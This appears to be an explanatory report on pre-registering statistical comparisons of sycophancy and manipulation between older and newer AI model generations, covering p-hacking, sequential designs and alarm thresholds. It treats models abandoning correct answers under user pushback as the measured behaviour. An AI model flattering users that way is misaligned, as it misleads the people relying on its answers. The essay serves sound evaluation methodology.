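A significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the evaluator would have run the same analysis whatever the scores had been. An evaluator who chooses the items, the judge's instructions, the exclusions, the metric or the stopping point after seeing scores can often find a version of the comparison in which two equally manipulative models appear to differ. Each choice may be defensible on its own, so this need not be dishonest. In the sycophancy audit by Gupta and colleagues, leaving out six items made a result significant.

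To pre-register an evaluation, researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. This lets readers check that they didn't choose the analysis for the result it gave, but it doesn't make the test more precise.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how often flexible choices produce false positives. They simulated 15,000 experiments with 20 observations per group and no real effect, then counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p < 0.05. For each choice, the middle column of the table gives a similar one in a manipulation test.

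| Choice left open | Similar choice in a manipulation test | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two related outcomes, or their average | Two ways of scoring manipulative cues | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first test fails | Adding items | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | Splitting the results by topic | 11.7% |
| Dropping one of three conditions | Dropping one of three instruction wordings | 12.6% |
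| All four | | 60.7% |

The last figure is a worst case, since it assumes that the researcher tries everything and reports whatever reaches significance. Simmons and colleagues showed that real data can also produce a false positive this way. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040), a difference the song cannot have caused.

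An evaluator who runs a batch of items, tests the gap, and runs another batch if it isn't significant also risks more false alarms, because each test is another opportunity for the gap to cross the threshold by chance. Testing twice, at equally spaced points, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8.3%, according to course slides from the University of Washington (2023). The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues that put the rate at 14.2% after five tests, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. The rate after five tests is lower than the 23% expected from five tests on separate data because each test includes the earlier data, so the results are related.

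### Registering before the newer model exists

Pre-registration works in traditional research because the data don't exist when researchers write the plan. But an evaluator can try dozens of prompts on a released language model and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

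They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. One asked models which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated (presumably none). The other asked which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next release in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They registered their experiment on 25 March 2026, and Grok 4.20 came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

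The diary result is weaker than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, but with 100 items a one-sided test needs 59% for significance. If the true rate is 50%, chance alone reaches 53% in about 31% of tests. In their results, 44 of 184 valid scores reached it. If these false effects were unrelated from one model to the next, about 76% would fail to recur, close to the observed 72.7%. Much of what the protocol blocked was therefore probably noise, which a repeat on fresh items would also have exposed. Blocking it is still useful, because an evaluator who searches many configurations is likely to end up with noise.

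The protocol suits comparisons between model generations because the evaluator can fix the plan before the newer model exists. Developers test unreleased versions, so they would have to register the plan before their first test of the new model.

The older model's scores can still bias the comparison if they influence the choice of items. Suppose an evaluator runs the older model once on a large pool and keeps only the 20% of items on which it manipulates. Its manipulation rate on those items is then 100%, but under the assumptions of the earlier resampling example, it would be only about 70% if the model were tested again. Comparing a new model with the original 100% would therefore make it look much safer even if its behavior were unchanged.

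Rerunning the older model alongside the newer one removes that error. It also keeps the judge and settings the same for both models and allows a paired comparison. But it doesn't remove all the selection bias. If the correlation between the two models' underlying probabilities is 0.5, an equally manipulative newer model would score about 45% on the kept items, against 70% for the older one, because the evaluator kept items on which the older model scored high. Evaluators should therefore choose items without using either model's scores.

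### A plan with numbers

The table outlines a hypothetical comparison of sycophancy in two generations of a model. Each conversation starts with a question and a correct answer, which the researchers wrote but present as the model's own. The user then either objects or, in the control condition, asks neutrally for a final answer.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and direction | The newer model's sycophancy rate differs from the older model's; the test is two-sided, and a rise is the main concern |
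| Smallest change that matters | 5 percentage points |
| Items and clusters | 600 questions, two on each of 300 facts; each fact is a cluster |
| Answers per item | Five after the objection and five after the neutral request, from each model |
| Primary metric | The share of correct answers abandoned after the objection, minus the share abandoned after the neutral request |
| Judge | One dated version with fixed instructions; it scores both models' answers in mixed order, without their names |
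| Models and settings | Exact version names, the same instructions and temperature, both models run in the same week |
| Exclusions | One rerun for an unreadable answer, then exclusion; no conclusion if more than 5% of either model's answers are unreadable |
| Analysis | Paired difference between the models, with standard errors clustered by fact |
| Correction | None for the primary metric; Holm for four secondary measures |
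| Stopping rule | One analysis, after both models have answered all 600 questions |

Some registration entries, such as the model and the metric, need to be stricter than they first appear. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes software that checks the model's identifier after every answer and aborts the run if it doesn't match the registered one. In the registration template by Thomas and colleagues, researchers write the metric as a formula over valid answers, define "valid" beforehand, and set a rate of invalid answers above which they will abandon the model.

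Suppose the variance of the score differences across questions is 0.14, with 0.10 from real differences between questions and 0.04 from randomness in the answers. With a design effect of 1.2 for the pairs of related questions, the standard error is √(0.14 × 1.2/600), or 1.7 points. The test then has about 85% power to detect a 5-point change. If a small pilot shows a larger variance, the researchers can add questions before they register the plan.

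### Three possible outcomes

The plan should also fix how the result will be interpreted. A simple rule has three outcomes:

- **Changed:** the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.
- **Equivalent within the margin:** the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points, as in an equivalence test.
- **Undecided:** neither condition holds.

In the example, the models count as changed if the observed gap is at least 3.3 points and as equivalent if it is at most 2.2 points. The result is undecided if the gap falls between those values. In a design where a gap can meet both conditions, the plan should call such a gap a real change that is too small to matter.

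A result of "changed" supports the claim that sycophancy rose or fell on questions like these, but not that it did so by at least 5 points. An observed rise of 4 points has an interval of 0.7 to 7.3, and the lower end would reach 5 only if the observed rise were at least 8.3. A result of "equivalent" supports the claim that the two models differ by less than 5 points on this measure. A result of "undecided" supports neither claim. The evaluator can then publish the interval and register a larger test, but can't keep adding questions to this one until it reaches a conclusion.

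| True rise | Changed | Equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 82% | 13% |
| 2.5 points | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| 5 points | 85% | 5% | 10% |

As the middle row shows, the design can easily produce any of the three outcomes when the true rise is half the margin. The margin should therefore be small enough that missing a rise of that size would matter little.

### When a missed rise costs more than a false alarm

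In safety monitoring, missing a real rise in manipulation may be worse than a false alarm. A developer loses time on further tests after a false alarm, but after a missed rise it may release a more manipulative model to millions of people.

A simplified calculation shows how much this should move the threshold. Suppose the true rise is either zero or δ. The observed rise above which raising an alarm costs less on average than staying silent is

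threshold = δ/2 + (SE²/δ) × ln(R)

where SE is the standard error of the difference. R is the cost of a false alarm times the probability of no rise, divided by the cost of a miss times the probability of a rise. The table uses δ = 5 points, the standard error of 1.7 points from the example, and equal probabilities for the two cases.

| Relative costs | Alarm above | False alarms | Missed 5-point rises |
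|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm costs four times as much as a miss | 3.3 points | 2.5% | 15% |
| Equal costs | 2.5 points | 7% | 7% |
| A miss costs four times as much as a false alarm | 1.7 points | 15% | 2.5% |

The first row has the same threshold as the conventional significance test, so in this example an evaluator who uses p < 0.05 to decide whether to worry is acting as if a false alarm were four times as bad as a miss. Few people would defend that weighting for manipulation. But the conclusion depends on the assumed probabilities. If only one generation in ten brings a 5-point rise, a miss has to be nine times as bad as a false alarm before the threshold falls to 2.5 points.

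A plan can include two thresholds. An observed rise above 1.7 points would lead to a second test on new questions, so a false alarm would do little harm. A public claim that the model has become more sycophantic would need to meet the stricter threshold. An undecided result would also lead to more testing before release.

### Stopping early without more false alarms

Researchers sometimes have good reason to look at results early, especially in human trials, where every extra conversation costs money and exposes another person to attempted manipulation. A sequential design allows a planned number of looks and uses a stricter threshold at each one, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The table gives the thresholds under three standard rules for three equally spaced looks, in standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

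| Rule | First look | Second look | Final look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 3.47 | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| Haybittle-Peto | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.98 |

Pocock's rule gives the best chance of stopping early, but a result with p = 0.03 at the final look can count as not significant. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* recommends thresholds that start strict and relax towards 0.05, because many clinicians find a verdict like that hard to accept and some authors think Pocock's rule makes stopping early too easy.

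The rules also differ in how many people a trial needs. Suppose a trial with one analysis needs 2,000 people for 90% power. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a Pocock design with two looks would need up to 2,200 people. It would average only about 1,550 if the true difference is as large as planned, because it would usually stop at the first look, and about 2,170 if there is no difference. An O'Brien-Fleming design with two looks would need a maximum of barely more than 2,000 people, and about 1,750 on average if the difference is as large as planned. It is the safer choice for comparing model generations, where the difference may well be small.

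Researchers can change the schedule of interim looks during a trial, as long as the timing doesn't depend on the results. An alpha-spending function, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, sets how much of the 5% false-positive rate a trial may use by each stage, so researchers can recalculate the thresholds if a look comes late. Trials can also stop for futility when the early data make the smallest difference of interest implausible, which saves the most data when the two models really are alike.

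Trials that stop early because of a significant result tend to exaggerate the difference, as tests with low power do, so *Sequential Analysis* recommends reporting an adjusted estimate beside the unadjusted one.

Tests on prompts can also use sequential designs if the items run in random order, but most take so little compute that they can be run in full. Sequential designs are more useful when each item is a long simulated conversation.

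### Who registers their tests

Some recent persuasion studies with human participants were pre-registered, and their published records show what registration fixes in advance and how often researchers depart from it.

| Study | Pre-registered | Fixed in advance | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | A yes-or-no outcome and the participant characteristics for the adjustment | Moved participants to the placebo group after a fault replaced a campaign video with a blank page |
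| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Yes | The main hypothesis and its direction, the method of adjustment, and three possible explanations | Left out additional participant characteristics that barely improved precision |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | No | A plan that they say they made before collecting data | Added analyses after seeing the results, and labelled them as such |

The changes in the first two studies are minor and disclosed, and readers can check them against the registration. Dalmiere and colleagues call their failure to register an oversight and guarantee that they settled their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. That may well be true, but readers can't check it without a registration.

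None of these registrations covered a direct comparison between an older and a newer model from the same company, and it is not established that any AI laboratory has registered one. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested one model. Its protocols and materials are public, which helps others repeat the test, but publishing methods with the results doesn't show which choices were made before the results were known.

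Registration is also spreading to tests that involve only models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which examines what models say about themselves, fixed the direction and size of each expected result, an equivalence margin, and the wording to use if a prediction failed. The researchers then scored the test data once. Nine of 13 outcomes came out exactly as specified, and readers could not have counted the other four without the registration.

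### Objections to registering

Registering a plan in advance need not be too slow to keep up with model releases. Thomas and colleagues calculated that someone who registered a plan on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model from any of four companies. The wait for one particular company's next model would be longer, but an evaluator comparing generations of that company's models has to wait for it anyway. The same plan can also cover several releases, so evaluators don't have to write a new one each time.

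A plan also can't cover behaviour that nobody foresaw. A new model might manipulate in a way that the registered metric misses. The evaluator can still report this, as long as the report labels it as a discovery separate from the planned test. A new registered test on new items can then confirm it. Plans can also change for good reasons before the results are known. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), on how models handle conflicting information, describes a dated amendment to a plan. The researchers wrote it after finding a measurement flaw in other tests, but before reading any answers or scores from the test it covered.

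A more serious problem is that published items may end up in the training data of the newer model but not the older one, which would make the newer model look better than it is. *Don't Pick a Winner* recorded a SHA-256 hash of each data file before running the test. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash, keep the items private, and later prove to an auditor that the list never changed. The hash doesn't show whether the items are any good, so someone independent still needs to read them. An evaluator could also register several lists and reveal only the most convenient one, unless the registry makes all of them visible. Private items still reach the company when the evaluator sends them to its servers, so the evaluator also needs an agreement that the company won't train on them.

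Finally, researchers don't always follow their registrations. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, planned to average scores by scenario and leave out empty answers. The analysis instead used individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a harm score of 4. Under the registered rule, five of six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). A table in the paper discloses this, so readers can decide which analysis to trust.

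*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation reduces every claim in the study to "descriptive only", and applies it to its own fourth study. This probably goes too far for trivial deviations and could discourage people from recording them. For a comparison of model generations, a better rule is to report the registered analysis first, whatever the result, and to put any revised analysis beside it with the reason for the change.
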